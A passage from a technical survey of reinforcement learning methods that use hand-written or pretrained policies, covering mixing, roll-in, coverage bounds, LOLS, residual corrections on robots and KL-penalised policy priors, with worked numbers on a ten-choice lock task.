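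When none of the old policies suited the task, the agent did about as well as the greedy learner did without them. That is useful protection, but greedy learning was a weak baseline, since a learner that started from scratch and gradually reduced its random exploration earned a higher return. The agent also needs some return to compare the policies. On the ten-choice lock, every $W_j$ stays at 0 until the first success, so the agent would keep picking policies at random.

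The same measurements can keep a collection of policies small. After each new task, Fernández and Veloso stored the new policy only if the best old policy had earned less than a set fraction of the new one's return. With the fraction set to one quarter, they had stored about 14 policies after 50 tasks in a building with 15 rooms. This suggests that an author would get most of the benefit by writing one rough policy per room.

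Ranking whole policies by their return wastes those that are right in only part of the task. In *Context-Aware Policy Reuse*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2019) let the agent choose which policy to follow in each state. They turn each supplied policy into an option that can start anywhere and add an option for every single action. The agent learns when to stop each option, and whenever it acts, it updates all the options that would have taken the same action. They prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy however poor the supplied policies are, because the single actions always remain available. The proof doesn't cover how long this takes, and Jong and colleagues showed in their maze how much extra options can slow exploration. On the lock, picking at random among the program and the two single actions is equivalent to mixing with $\beta = 1/3$ if every option stops after one step.

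### Crediting the learner for its own choices

Q-learning can train on the mixture's experience without any change, because its update doesn't depend on which policy chose the action. Policy-gradient methods do need a change. REINFORCE, for example, raises the probability of actions that preceded a high return. Its update assumes that the learned policy chose those actions, but under mixing the written policy may have chosen most of them.

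The correct update uses the gradient of the mixture's log-probability. The written policy does not depend on $\theta$, so its term disappears when differentiating $\mu$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \mu(a|s) = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$$

Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, this equals

$$w(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s), \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\beta\,\hat\pi(a|s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)}$$

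The result is the usual gradient multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. By Bayes' rule, the weight is the probability that the learner chose the action, given that the agent took it. Suppose there are two actions, $\beta = 0.9$, and the learner gives each action a probability of 0.5. The action that the written policy recommends has a weight of $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.05, because the written policy probably chose it. The other action has a weight of 1, because only the learner could have chosen it. An agent could also record who chose each action and train only on the learner's choices. This gives the same gradient on average, but with more noise.

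Without the weight, the learner tends to copy the written policy whether or not its advice is good. If both actions lead to a return of 1, the correct gradient is zero on average, but the uncorrected gradient favours the recommended action because the agent takes it more often. Subtracting the expected return from each return would remove the bias in this example, but not in general.

Even the corrected gradient improves the mixture's return, which can differ from the learner's own. If a written controller always steers a little too far left, a learner that shares control with it may learn to steer too far right. The learner then has to unlearn this correction as $\beta$ falls, which is a reason to lower $\beta$ gradually.

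### Three control tasks

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues combined mixing with policy gradients in two control tasks. In Lunar Lander, a ship must land gently, and it can fire its main engine, fire one of two side thrusters, or do nothing. Their RLang program is a short list of rules. For example, once a leg touches the ground, the program fires the main engine if the ship is still falling too fast and otherwise does nothing. They trained the learner with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, and started $\beta$ at 0.5.

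In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program pushes in the direction the pole is rotating. Here they used REINFORCE and started $\beta$ at 0.7. After every update, they multiplied $\beta$ by 0.99 in CartPole and by 0.9999 in Lunar Lander, so it halved about every 69 updates in CartPole and every 6,900 in Lunar Lander.

In both tasks, the agent with the program started with higher returns than the agent without it and kept improving, based on learning curves averaged over five random seeds. The pseudocode passes the mixture's experience to a standard policy-gradient update without the weight $w$. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so all returns are positive, and an uncorrected update pushes the learner toward copying the program. Copying a good program would speed up early learning.

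In the third task, Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Pushing left when the car is moving left, and right otherwise, is almost enough to solve it. Without any learning, this two-rule policy earned an average return of −119 over 100 episodes, where −110 counts as solving the task. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the car takes about nine steps too many on average. Learning from scratch is hard because random pushes rarely get the car out, but an agent that starts with the written policy has very little left to learn.

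All three programs give mostly sensible advice. None of the experiments tested what mixing does with advice that is wrong.

### Wrong rules and missing rules

The lock shows how much wrong advice can cost. Suppose $\beta = 0.9$ and the learner still chooses at random. Where the program is right, the agent makes the right choice with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$. Where the program is wrong, the agent succeeds only if the learner gets a turn and guesses correctly, which has probability 0.05. Where the program is silent, the probability is 0.5. Multiplying these over ten choices gives the average number of episodes before the first success:

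| Program | $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right at every step | 1.7 | 18 |
| One wrong rule | 32 | 53 |
| Two wrong rules | 600 | 160 |
| Three wrong rules | 11,500 | 480 |
| Silent for three steps, right for seven | 11 | 60 |

Random play without a program takes 1,024 episodes. At $\beta = 0.9$, a program with seven right rules and three wrong ones takes 11,500 episodes, eleven times as long. If the author deletes the three wrong rules, the wait drops to 11 episodes. Compared with a right rule, each wrong rule multiplies the wait by $0.95/0.05 = 19$, and each missing rule multiplies it by $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$.

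A lower $\beta$ makes errors cheaper and good advice less valuable. For a program with $k$ wrong rules out of $n$, the probability of success is

$$\Big(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\Big)^{n-k}\Big(\frac{1-\beta}{2}\Big)^{k}$$

which is highest at $\beta = 1 - 2k/n$. With one error in ten, the best value is 0.8 and the wait is 26 episodes. With three errors, it is 0.4 and the wait is 450. With five or more, the agent does best to ignore the program.

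The same arithmetic shows when an author should leave out a doubtful rule. If the author believes a rule is right with probability $p$, including it at $\beta = 0.9$ multiplies the expected wait by $p/0.95 + (1-p)/0.05$, while leaving it out multiplies the wait by 2. The rule shortens the average wait only if $p$ is above 0.95. In general the threshold is $(1+\beta)/2$, which is 0.75 at $\beta = 0.5$. An author who is 80% sure of a rule should leave it out at $\beta = 0.9$ and include it at $\beta = 0.5$.

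$\beta$ still has to be set well if it is lowered during training. If $\beta$ falls by 1% per episode, it passes from 0.6 to 0.2 in about 110 episodes. With three wrong rules, the agent succeeds at most once in 450 episodes even at the best setting, so $\beta$ will probably leave the useful range before the agent finds any reward. The schedule should depend on whether the agent is succeeding as well as on training time.

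The agent also has to choose between the program and the learner at every step. If it chose only once per episode, a single wrong rule would make all the program's episodes fail, and at $\beta = 0.9$ the agent would open the lock once in 10,240 episodes.

### Starting with the written policy

Mixing spreads the written policy's choices over the whole episode. Roll-in puts them all at the beginning, so the learner starts from states that it would rarely reach by itself. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, use it in the following way:

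1. The written policy acts for the first $h$ steps. At the start of training, $h$ is about the number of steps that the policy needs to complete the task.
2. The learner acts for the rest of the episode and trains on the new experience.
3. When the combined performance is high enough, the agent reduces $h$ and repeats the process.
4. Training continues until $h$ is 0 and the learner performs the whole task.

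In the experiments, the agent reduced $h$ whenever its recent average return came close to its previous best. The learner can have its own network, which avoids the collapse that often occurs when an agent copies a policy and trains it with a fresh value estimate.

The lock again gives exact numbers. Take the coarse program that makes each right choice with probability 0.8, which succeeds in about 11% of episodes however long it runs. It first hands over before the tenth choice, then before the ninth, and so on. At each stage the learner has to find only one new choice, because it already knows the later ones. If the program acts for $h$ steps, the chance of success is $0.8^h \times 0.5$, so the expected total is

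$$\sum_{h=0}^{9} \frac{2}{0.8^h} \approx 67 \text{ episodes}$$

The learner then opens the lock every time. A one-step Q-learner without the program needs 2,046 episodes.

### Coverage

As the lock shows, epsilon-greedy exploration from scratch can need a number of episodes exponential in the length of the task. Uchendu and colleagues prove that roll-in avoids this when the written policy has good coverage, which they measure by

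$$C = \max_{s,h} \frac{d_h^*(s)}{d_h^{\hat\pi}(s)}$$

where $d_h^*(s)$ is the probability that an optimal policy is in state $s$ at step $h$, and $d_h^{\hat\pi}(s)$ is the same probability for the written policy. A small $C$ means that the written policy often visits every state that matters. (In large tasks, the states can be replaced by features that contain everything relevant to the decision.)

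For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, they prove that the gap to the optimal return after $T$ episodes is at most about

$$\frac{C\,H^{7/3}(SA)^{1/3}}{T^{1/3}}$$

with epsilon-greedy exploration. A more careful exploration rule called FALCON+ improves this to $C H^{5/2} S^{1/2} A / T^{1/2}$. If $C$ doubles, the agent needs eight times as many episodes under the first bound and four times as many under the second.

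The proof covers a simplified agent that learns one decision at a time, starting with the last. The agent keeps all later decisions fixed and treats the reward that follows as the reward for the current decision. Its total loss compared with an optimal policy is the sum of its losses at each step, measured in the states that an optimal policy visits. The agent trains in the states that the written policy visits instead, and $C$ limits how much this difference in states can increase the loss.

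Coverage depends on the states a policy visits, not on the actions it chooses there. Two programs for the ten-step lock can each have nine right rules and a success rate of zero, yet differ in coverage. If only the last rule is wrong, the program still reaches every position, so its coverage is perfect, with $C = 1$, and the learner can correct the last choice in two episodes on average. If only the first rule is wrong, the program never reaches the second position, and $C$ is infinite.

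The improvement from exponential to polynomial also depends on $C$ staying moderate as the task grows. The program that is right with probability 0.8 at each position reaches the tenth position in 13% of episodes, so $C$ is 7.5. On a lock with 50 choices, $C$ would be about 56,000. If a program's small errors build up in this way, $C$ can itself grow exponentially and cancel the improvement.

### Results with roll-in

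Uchendu and colleagues trained the starting policy on recorded data instead of having a programmer write it. For tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze or a robot hand manipulates objects, they used IQL, which trains first on recorded steps and then in the environment. For tasks in which a robot arm uses camera images to pick up either any object or a particular one, they used QT-Opt, a form of Q-learning for robots. QT-Opt started with the demonstrations in its stored experience when it ran without roll-in, but with roll-in, only the starting policy trained on them.

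| Task | Recorded data | Without roll-in | With roll-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, fixed goals | 10,000 steps | 0.1 | 16.7 |
| Medium maze, fixed goals | 100,000 steps | 32.8 | 86.7 |
| Medium maze, fixed goals | 1 million steps | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| Opening a door | 100,000 steps | 50.2 | 28.5 |
| Picking up any object | 20 demonstrations | 0% | 91% |
| Picking up any object | 2,000 demonstrations | 92% | 93% |
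| Picking up a particular object | 20 demonstrations | 29% | 54% |
| Picking up a particular object | 2,000 demonstrations | 15% | 52% |

The maze and door scores are on a standard scale and are averages over 20 runs, while the grasping results are averages over three. Roll-in helped most when data was scarce. With plenty of data, it made little difference in the maze and did worse at opening the door.

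Even poor starting policies helped with grasping. A policy trained to copy 20 demonstrations picked up the requested object only 5% of the time, but the learner that started from it reached 54%. Another starting policy picked up some object in 90% of attempts but the requested one in only 5%. It still helped the learner far more than having no starting policy, and almost as much as a policy trained on the requested objects. This fits the theory, since reaching into the bin and closing the gripper leads to useful states even when the robot grasps the wrong object.

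Uchendu and colleagues also tried choosing $h$ at random in every episode instead of reducing it in stages. On the grasping tasks, the random version learned more slowly at first but ended at about the same level. In the medium maze with 100,000 recorded steps, it scored 56.2, compared with 86.7 for the staged version. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from the states the starting policy reaches, although the maze result shows that reducing $h$ in stages can matter too.

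A bad starting policy can make roll-in slower than random exploration. For example, a policy that stands still in a maze uses up the first $h$ steps of every episode and leaves the learner where it began, with fewer steps left.

*Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to policy gradients and a series of gradually harder tasks. Its algorithm, ROLLIN, starts some episodes in states that the previous task's policy visits and the others in the usual starting states. It also initializes each new policy with the previous policy's parameters. The known bound for learning the final task directly is exponential in the number of states, while the bound for ROLLIN is polynomial. However, each task must be very similar to the one before it, and someone has to supply a nearly optimal policy for the first. An expert could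 write that policy if the first task is easy, such as standing still before learning to walk.

### Data and computation

Coverage also matters when the starting policy is a language model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies a model that already produces good responses with some small probability and learns from rewards to produce them more often. The paper defines coverage by the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the original model. This requirement is stricter than the one for roll-in because it concerns the responses as well as the states from which the model chooses them.

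They distinguish the number of responses that need a reward from the number that the model has to generate, two quantities that the lock combines. An algorithm that explores deliberately can need few rewards even when coverage is poor. In the worst case, however, the number of generated responses must grow in proportion to the coverage ratio, up to a limit that depends on the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. An algorithm can avoid this growth only by searching a space that grows exponentially with the number of features, or by requesting rewards for a large share of all possible responses.

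The reason is that the learner can't request a reward for a response it has never generated. If only one response is good and the model rarely produces it, the learner will usually have to generate many responses to find it. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that generates many responses but requests rewards only for those that differ enough from earlier ones. The computation it needs is polynomial in the coverage ratio, but the number of reward requests doesn't depend on that ratio.

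Under stronger assumptions, exploring one word fragment at a time replaces the ratio for whole responses with the ratio for single fragments. On the lock, the equivalent ratios for a program that is right with probability 0.8 for each choice are 9.3 for the whole sequence and 1.25 for one choice. For random play, they are 1,024 and 2. To use the smaller ratio, the learner must be able to return to a partly finished response and try different continuations.

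### Finishing with the written policy

Roll-in works poorly when the written policy has errors near the start of a task. The order can also be reversed, so that the learner makes the first choices and the written policy finishes. The table shows the average wait for the first success on the lock when one rule is wrong, the learner chooses at random, and the handover happens at the best possible point.

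| Position of the wrong rule | Mixing with $\beta = 0.9$ | Written policy starts | Written policy finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 | 16 |
| 7 | 32 | 16 | 128 |
| 10 | 32 | 2 | 1,024 |

An author should let the program choose the actions at the beginning or the end of an episode, depending on which part of the program they trust more. Mixing is safer if the author has no idea where the error is. An agent that doesn't know the best of the ten handover points and picks one at random would wait five to ten times as long as the last two columns show.

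Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, developed an algorithm of this kind called LOLS. It is for tasks such as working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, where a program makes a series of decisions and then receives a loss for the complete answer. For each training sentence and each decision point, LOLS takes these steps:

1. The learner makes all the decisions up to that point.
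2. The algorithm tries every available action there.
3. After each action, the written policy finishes with probability $\beta$, and the learner finishes otherwise.
4. The learner trains to prefer the actions that led to the lowest loss.

Chang and colleagues prove that always starting with the written policy can fail, even if that policy is optimal. Suppose the written policy could finish perfectly after either of two first actions, A or B, but always takes A. The learner then never trains in the states that follow B. A and B look equally good in its data, so it may choose B and then make mistakes it never learned to avoid. Uchendu and colleagues' agent avoids this problem because the written policy hands over control earlier and earlier until the learner controls the whole episode.

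If a weak written policy finishes every attempt, an action that could lead to an excellent result can look bad because the policy chooses the later actions poorly. Letting the learner finish some of the attempts shows how well that action works when the learner chooses what follows.

The guarantee for LOLS combines two comparisons. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected loss of a policy and $\bar\pi$ is the average of the learned policies, then

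$$\beta\,\big(J(\bar\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big) + (1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J(\bar\pi) - J_t(\bar\pi)\big) \le T\delta$$

where $J_t(\bar\pi)$ is the lowest loss that $\bar\pi$ could achieve by changing only its decision at step $t$, and $\delta$ is a learning error. The first term compares the learner with the written policy, and the sum measures how much it could gain by changing single decisions. If $\delta$ is small, the learner is either about as good as the written policy, with little to gain from any single change, or substantially better than the written policy. This holds however bad the written policy is, although $\delta$ doesn't always shrink to zero.

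The guarantee is weak when reward is sparse. A policy with two wrong choices on the lock can't improve by changing either one alone, so it is already locally optimal. Chang and colleagues also prove that the number of updates needed to reach a local optimum through single changes can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

Their parsing experiment tested the written policy at three levels of quality. The optimal version always led to the best structure still possible. The mediocre version chose the right action only when it was obvious, and the bad version chose arbitrary legal actions. The scores are the percentage of words that the parser attached correctly when the learner started.

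| Written policy | Written policy finishes | Either finishes, $\beta = 0.5$ | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Sharing the finish between the written policy and the learner barely lowered the score when the written policy was optimal, and raised it by 13.6 points when the written policy was bad. When the bad policy started instead of the learner, the score never rose above 68.7. Oddly, arbitrary actions at the finish scored 1.9 points higher than the learner alone, but the scores have no error bars, so this gap may be due to chance.

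These results rely on trying several actions from the same point, which is possible with a stored sentence but not usually with a robot. Chang and colleagues also give a version for a learner that sees the result of only one attempt per example. On a small share of the examples, it takes one random action at one random point and multiplies the resulting loss by the number of available actions to account for those it didn't try. This makes the estimates much noisier. Part of the average regret may never disappear, and the rest falls only with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the rest takes about eight times as many examples.

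## Learning corrections to the written policy, or staying close to it

Mixing and roll-in stop using the written policy once the learner chooses every action. Two other approaches use it throughout training. In residual learning, the agent adds a learned correction to the written policy's action. With a policy prior, the agent learns a complete policy, but the training objective penalizes departures from the written one.

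### Adding a correction

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, define a residual policy as

$$\pi_\theta(s) = \hat\pi(s) + f_\theta(s)$$

where $\hat\pi(s)$ is the written policy's action and the neural network $f_\theta$ supplies the correction. The actions must be numbers, such as forces or speeds, so the method suits a controller that pushes in the right direction with the wrong force. It doesn't apply to the lock, whose choices are binary.

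Training changes only $f_\theta$. The gradient of the sum with respect to $\theta$ is the gradient of $f_\theta$ alone, so the written policy can contain conditions, searches or anything else a computer can run. The learner can treat the written policy as part of the environment, where choosing the correction $a$ in state $s$ has the same effect as taking the action $\hat\pi(s) + a$. Any learning algorithm for continuous actions can therefore train the correction.

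The correction should start at zero, so that the agent initially performs exactly as well as the written policy. Silver and colleagues set the weights in the network's last layer to zero and leave the earlier layers random. If the earlier layers were also zero, the last layer would receive no information about the state, and the network could learn only the same correction for every state.

Starting with a zero correction protects a good written policy only briefly. Silver and colleagues use an actor-critic method, in which one network, the actor, produces the corrections and another, the critic, estimates the Q-function. Each update adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimates. An untrained critic's estimates are arbitrary, so the first updates could easily make the policy worse. The agent therefore holds the correction at zero and trains only the critic until the critic's error falls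 below a threshold. Performance still dipped early in their experiments. A stricter threshold reduced the dip but made little difference to the total training time.

### Six tasks with imperfect controllers

Silver and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds each. Five of the tasks gave a reward only when an object was at its target. The agent that learned from scratch used the same algorithm, including hindsight experience replay, which treats wherever the object ended up as if it had been the target. Hindsight experience replay makes this agent a much stronger baseline than plain trial and error.

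| Task | Fault in the written policy | Written policy alone | Learning from scratch | With a learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Plans with a few coarse moves | 50% | Nearly 100% after 2 million steps | 100%, and reaches 90% with about a tenth of the data |
| Push a slippery block | Expects more friction | 45% | 100% | 100% after about as many steps |
| Pick up and place a block | Overshoots and oscillates | 50% | 100% | 100% after 1 million steps, nearly ten times faster |
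| Drag a block with a hook, noisy sensors | Drops or misses the hook | 15% | No real success | 80% |
| Drag varied objects over bumps with a hook | Expects a cube on a flat table | 55% | No real success | Just under 80% |

In the sixth task, a robot arm pushed a cylinder. The initial controller planned with a model learned from data, so nobody had written it for the task. Adding a learned correction improved on that controller, and learning the correction was faster than learning from scratch.

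Learning a correction to the written policy helped most on the two hook tasks, which the agent without the written policy could not learn at all. It helped least on the slippery block task, where the written policy improved early performance but the agent without it reached 100% just as soon.

Silver and colleagues also tried mixing to find out whether the written policy helped only by leading the agent to rewards. Mixing generally did better than learning from scratch but worse than learning a correction. With noisy sensors, mixing had barely begun to succeed after 5 million steps. It likely did worse than the correction because a learner under mixing must eventually reproduce the whole routine of fetching and using the hook, while a correction only has to repair it.

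### Corrections on real robots

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) used the same idea on a real robot arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. The written controller moved the gripper to the right place but did not account for the blocks it might touch. When the standing blocks were straight, the controller succeeded in all 20 trials, with or without a correction. When they could start at an angle of 20 degrees, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the corrected version in 15. The agent had learned to nudge the blocks into line, which would be hard to program by hand.

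This took about 8,000 steps, or three hours. An agent that learned from scratch improved more slowly and ended with a lower return, both in simulation and on the robot. Johannink and colleagues give no success rate for that agent. They also added a constant error to the robot's movements. In simulation, the controller's return fell as this error grew, while the return of the corrected policy stayed about the same. A constant error is the easiest kind for this method to correct, since the network can learn to subtract it.

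A correction can also ruin a controller that works. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to plug in three kinds of connector. The written controller moved the plug toward the socket in proportion to the distance between them. The learner received only a small camera image, and its reward depended on how closely that image matched a picture of the completed insertion. The table gives success rates over 25 attempts, first with the socket's position known exactly and then with a 1 mm error.

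| Method | USB | D-Sub | Model-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 100% / 60% | 100% / 44% | 52% / 24% |
| SAC from scratch | 36% / 32% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Controller with SAC correction | 100% / 80% | 100% / 64% | 100% / 76% |
| Controller with TD3 correction | 0% / 0% | 52% / 52% | 0% / 0% |

SAC and TD3 are actor-critic algorithms, but SAC learns how much randomness its actions should have, while TD3 learns a single action for each state and adds a fixed amount of noise during training. The correction helped with SAC wherever the controller had room to improve, but with TD3 it turned a controller that always plugged in the USB connector into one that never did. Schoettler and colleagues observed that TD3's outputs drifted to the extremes of the permitted range, where a correction can overwhelm the controller. A good starting policy therefore doesn't guarantee a good final one,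 so it makes sense to keep the uncorrected controller available.

### Deciding where to correct

A correction that applies everywhere also disturbs the states where the original policy was already right. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, add the correction only where the base policy is unsure:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_b & \text{if } u(s) < \tau \\ a_b + a_r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \tau = U e^{-t/D}$$

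Here $a_b$ is the base action, $a_r$ the correction, $u(s)$ the uncertainty and $t$ the number of steps so far. With a typical $D$ of 200,000, the threshold falls to 37% of its initial value $U$ after 200,000 steps and 14% after 400,000, and eventually the correction applies everywhere.

The base policies were trained on demonstrations, so uncertainty can be measured either by the distance from the current state to the nearest demonstrated state or by the disagreement among several policies trained on the same demonstrations. Dodeja and colleagues also gave the critic the complete action instead of the correction alone. Their base policies chose actions partly at random, so the state did not determine which base action a correction had modified.

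In simulated lifting, placing and kitchen tasks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including ordinary residual learning. In one placing task with camera images, the success rate of ordinary residual learning fell to 0% before recovering, while a version built on several base policies avoided the early drop. When the threshold was kept constant, the agent stayed near the base policy's original performance.

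The method assumes that a confident policy is also correct. In two kitchen tasks, the demonstrations included a lot of aimless play. States from that play counted as familiar even though the actions in them achieved nothing, and the agent failed to improve on the base policy when it used the distance measure. Written programs can have the same problem. A program that returns "unknown" shows exactly where its gaps are, but it applies a wrong rule with the same confidence as a right one. The correction would then stay off where the agent needs it most, until the threshold fell.

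A person who watches the robot can supply the missing information. In *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), an operator takes over whenever a real robot is about to fail. The difference between the operator's action and the base policy's is a direct training target for the correction. The agent also receives a small penalty for the last three actions before each of the first two takeovers in an episode. Again, the base policy came from demonstrations instead of a program.

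The table shows final success rates on 50 starting positions per task. Training lasted up to 20 minutes for the easy peg and 45 minutes for each of the other tasks.

| Method | Peg, easy | Peg, hard | Vent lid | Cable, 2 cameras | Cable, 3 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, 20 demonstrations | 36% | 28% | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| Base policy, 100 demonstrations | 84% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
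| Operator's help, learning the whole task | 100% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Correction without an operator, 100 demonstrations | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Res-HIL, 20 demonstrations | 100% | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

For the cable, which the robot had to route around an obstacle before plugging it in, the operator's help was not enough for an agent that had to learn the whole task, and learning a correction was not enough without the operator's help. The fourth row shows the same risk as the connector results. Within the time allowed, learning a correction without the operator's help reduced success on the easy peg from 84% to 4%.

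Iavorskaia and colleagues also removed parts of the method on the easy peg task. Without the zero initial correction, the agent still reached 100% success but took 16 minutes instead of 8. Without the operator's actions as a direct training target, it reached only 20% in 30 minutes.

A fair comparison must include the operator's time. Recording 100 demonstrations of the cable task took an hour, so recording 20 took about 12 minutes. Res-HIL then reached 92% with three cameras after 10 minutes of training supervised by the operator. It therefore matched the policy trained on 100 demonstrations with about 22 minutes of the operator's time instead of an hour. On the vent lid task, Res-HIL reached only 50% after 10 minutes of training, while the policy trained on 45 minutes of recordings reached 80%. Res-HIL overtook that policy after more supervision.

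### When the plan itself is wrong

Designers often limit the size of the learned correction for safety, but a small correction can't fix a written policy whose plan is wrong. Suppose a robot steers with values from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and at a fork the written policy steers left at −0.6. Only the passage on the right leads to the goal, and entering it requires at least 0.3. If the correction is limited to 0.2, the robot can't steer further right than −0.4, so it always goes left.

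Removing the limit makes the right passage possible but unlikely. If the robot explores by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, it needs a deviation 4.5 times that size, which occurs about three times in a million steps. Long before that, the learner will also start to favor the left passage because of small improvements it finds there.

In *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge*, Yoneda, Schaff and colleagues (2021) added a learned correction to their first controller for a competition using three-fingered robots. The controller calculated the fingertip forces needed to push a cube towards its target. In simulation, where scores closer to zero are better, the correction improved the average score from −458 to −122 when only the cube's position mattered. When its orientation mattered too, the score did not improve, going from −1,421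 to −1,527 with the correction.

To turn the cube, the robot often has to put it down and grasp it differently. Yoneda and colleagues added a planner that searched for a suitable grasp and path, which raised the score to −1,127. Adding a correction raised it to −999, but this gain may be due to chance because scores varied by several hundred points between the ten test episodes. The real robot showed the same pattern. The force controller scored −45,320 alone, −45,370 with a correction, −23,517 with the planner, and −20,448 with both the planner and a correction. For this kind of fault, it is better to change the program before training a correction to it.

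### A penalty for departing from the written policy

A policy prior $\pi_0(a|s)$ works with any kind of action, including the binary choices of the lock. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the price of disagreement.

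The best policy has a simple form. In a single state, let $Q(a)$ be the value of each action, including any later penalties. The agent has to choose $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} = \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{\pi(a)}$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$$

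Substituting $Z\pi^*(a)$ for the numerator turns the objective into $\alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the prior multiplied by $e^{Q/\alpha}$ and rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose there are two actions, and the prior gives a probability of only 0.01 to the one whose value is higher by 1. The odds in favour of that action are then $(0.01/0.99)\,e^{1/\alpha}$.

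| Temperature | Probability of the right action |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | Over 99% |

The two actions become equally likely at a temperature of about 0.22. If the prior gave the right action a probability of one in a million, the temperature would have to fall to about 0.07. That probability is 10,000 times smaller, but the required temperature is only about three times lower because it depends on the logarithm of the probability.

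That calculation assumes the agent already knows the values. To learn them, it has to try the right action, which takes about a hundred attempts with the first prior and a million with the second. Until the agent finds a difference in value, the formula returns the prior at any temperature. A low temperature therefore keeps the early guidance, but it also makes the policy sensitive to errors in the estimated values. At a temperature of 0.1, an error of 0.5 in one estimate changes the odds by a factor of about 150.

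A prior probability of zero stays at zero at every temperature, since multiplying can't raise it. A deterministic program used as a prior is therefore a hard constraint, much like a mask that removes actions. The author has to soften it first, for example by following the program with probability 0.98 and choosing at random otherwise. With two actions, the one the program rejects then has a probability of 0.01. Where the program doesn't specify an action, the author can use a uniform prior, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, or turn off the penalty.

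### Several mistakes in one task

Mistakes add up over a task. On the lock with $\gamma = 1$, the formula holds for whole sequences of choices if we replace $\pi_0$ with the prior probability of the complete sequence. The table uses a program softened in this way.

| Wrong rules | Success rate of the prior | Best penalised policy at 0.2 | Best penalised policy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
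| One | 0.9% | 58% | 99.5% |
| Two | 0.009% | 1.4% | 67% |
| Three | 0.00009% | 0.01% | 2% |

The agent receives a reward of 1 for opening the lock, however many rules it overrules, but each overruled rule adds a separate penalty. With three wrong rules and a temperature of 0.1, the agent does better by leaving the lock closed nearly all the time. Further training doesn't change this, because the penalty is part of the objective. The agent can reach the best unpenalised policy only if the temperature falls.

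Finding the first reward is a separate obstacle. An agent that samples from the prior takes about 110 episodes to find it when one rule is wrong, and about 10,800 when two are wrong, which is ten times as long as random play takes. A less confident prior would shorten the search when two rules are wrong.

### Confidence in the wrong states

For continuous actions, the prior is usually a bell curve with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If the learner's policy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is

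$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_0^2$ can make the penalty very large when $\sigma_0$ is small. If the two means differ by 0.5, that difference adds 12.5 to the penalty when $\sigma_0 = 0.1$ and 1,250 when $\sigma_0 = 0.01$. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, prove that the gradient also grows without limit as $\sigma_0$ shrinks. The agent's updates then depend almost entirely on the prior rather than the reward.

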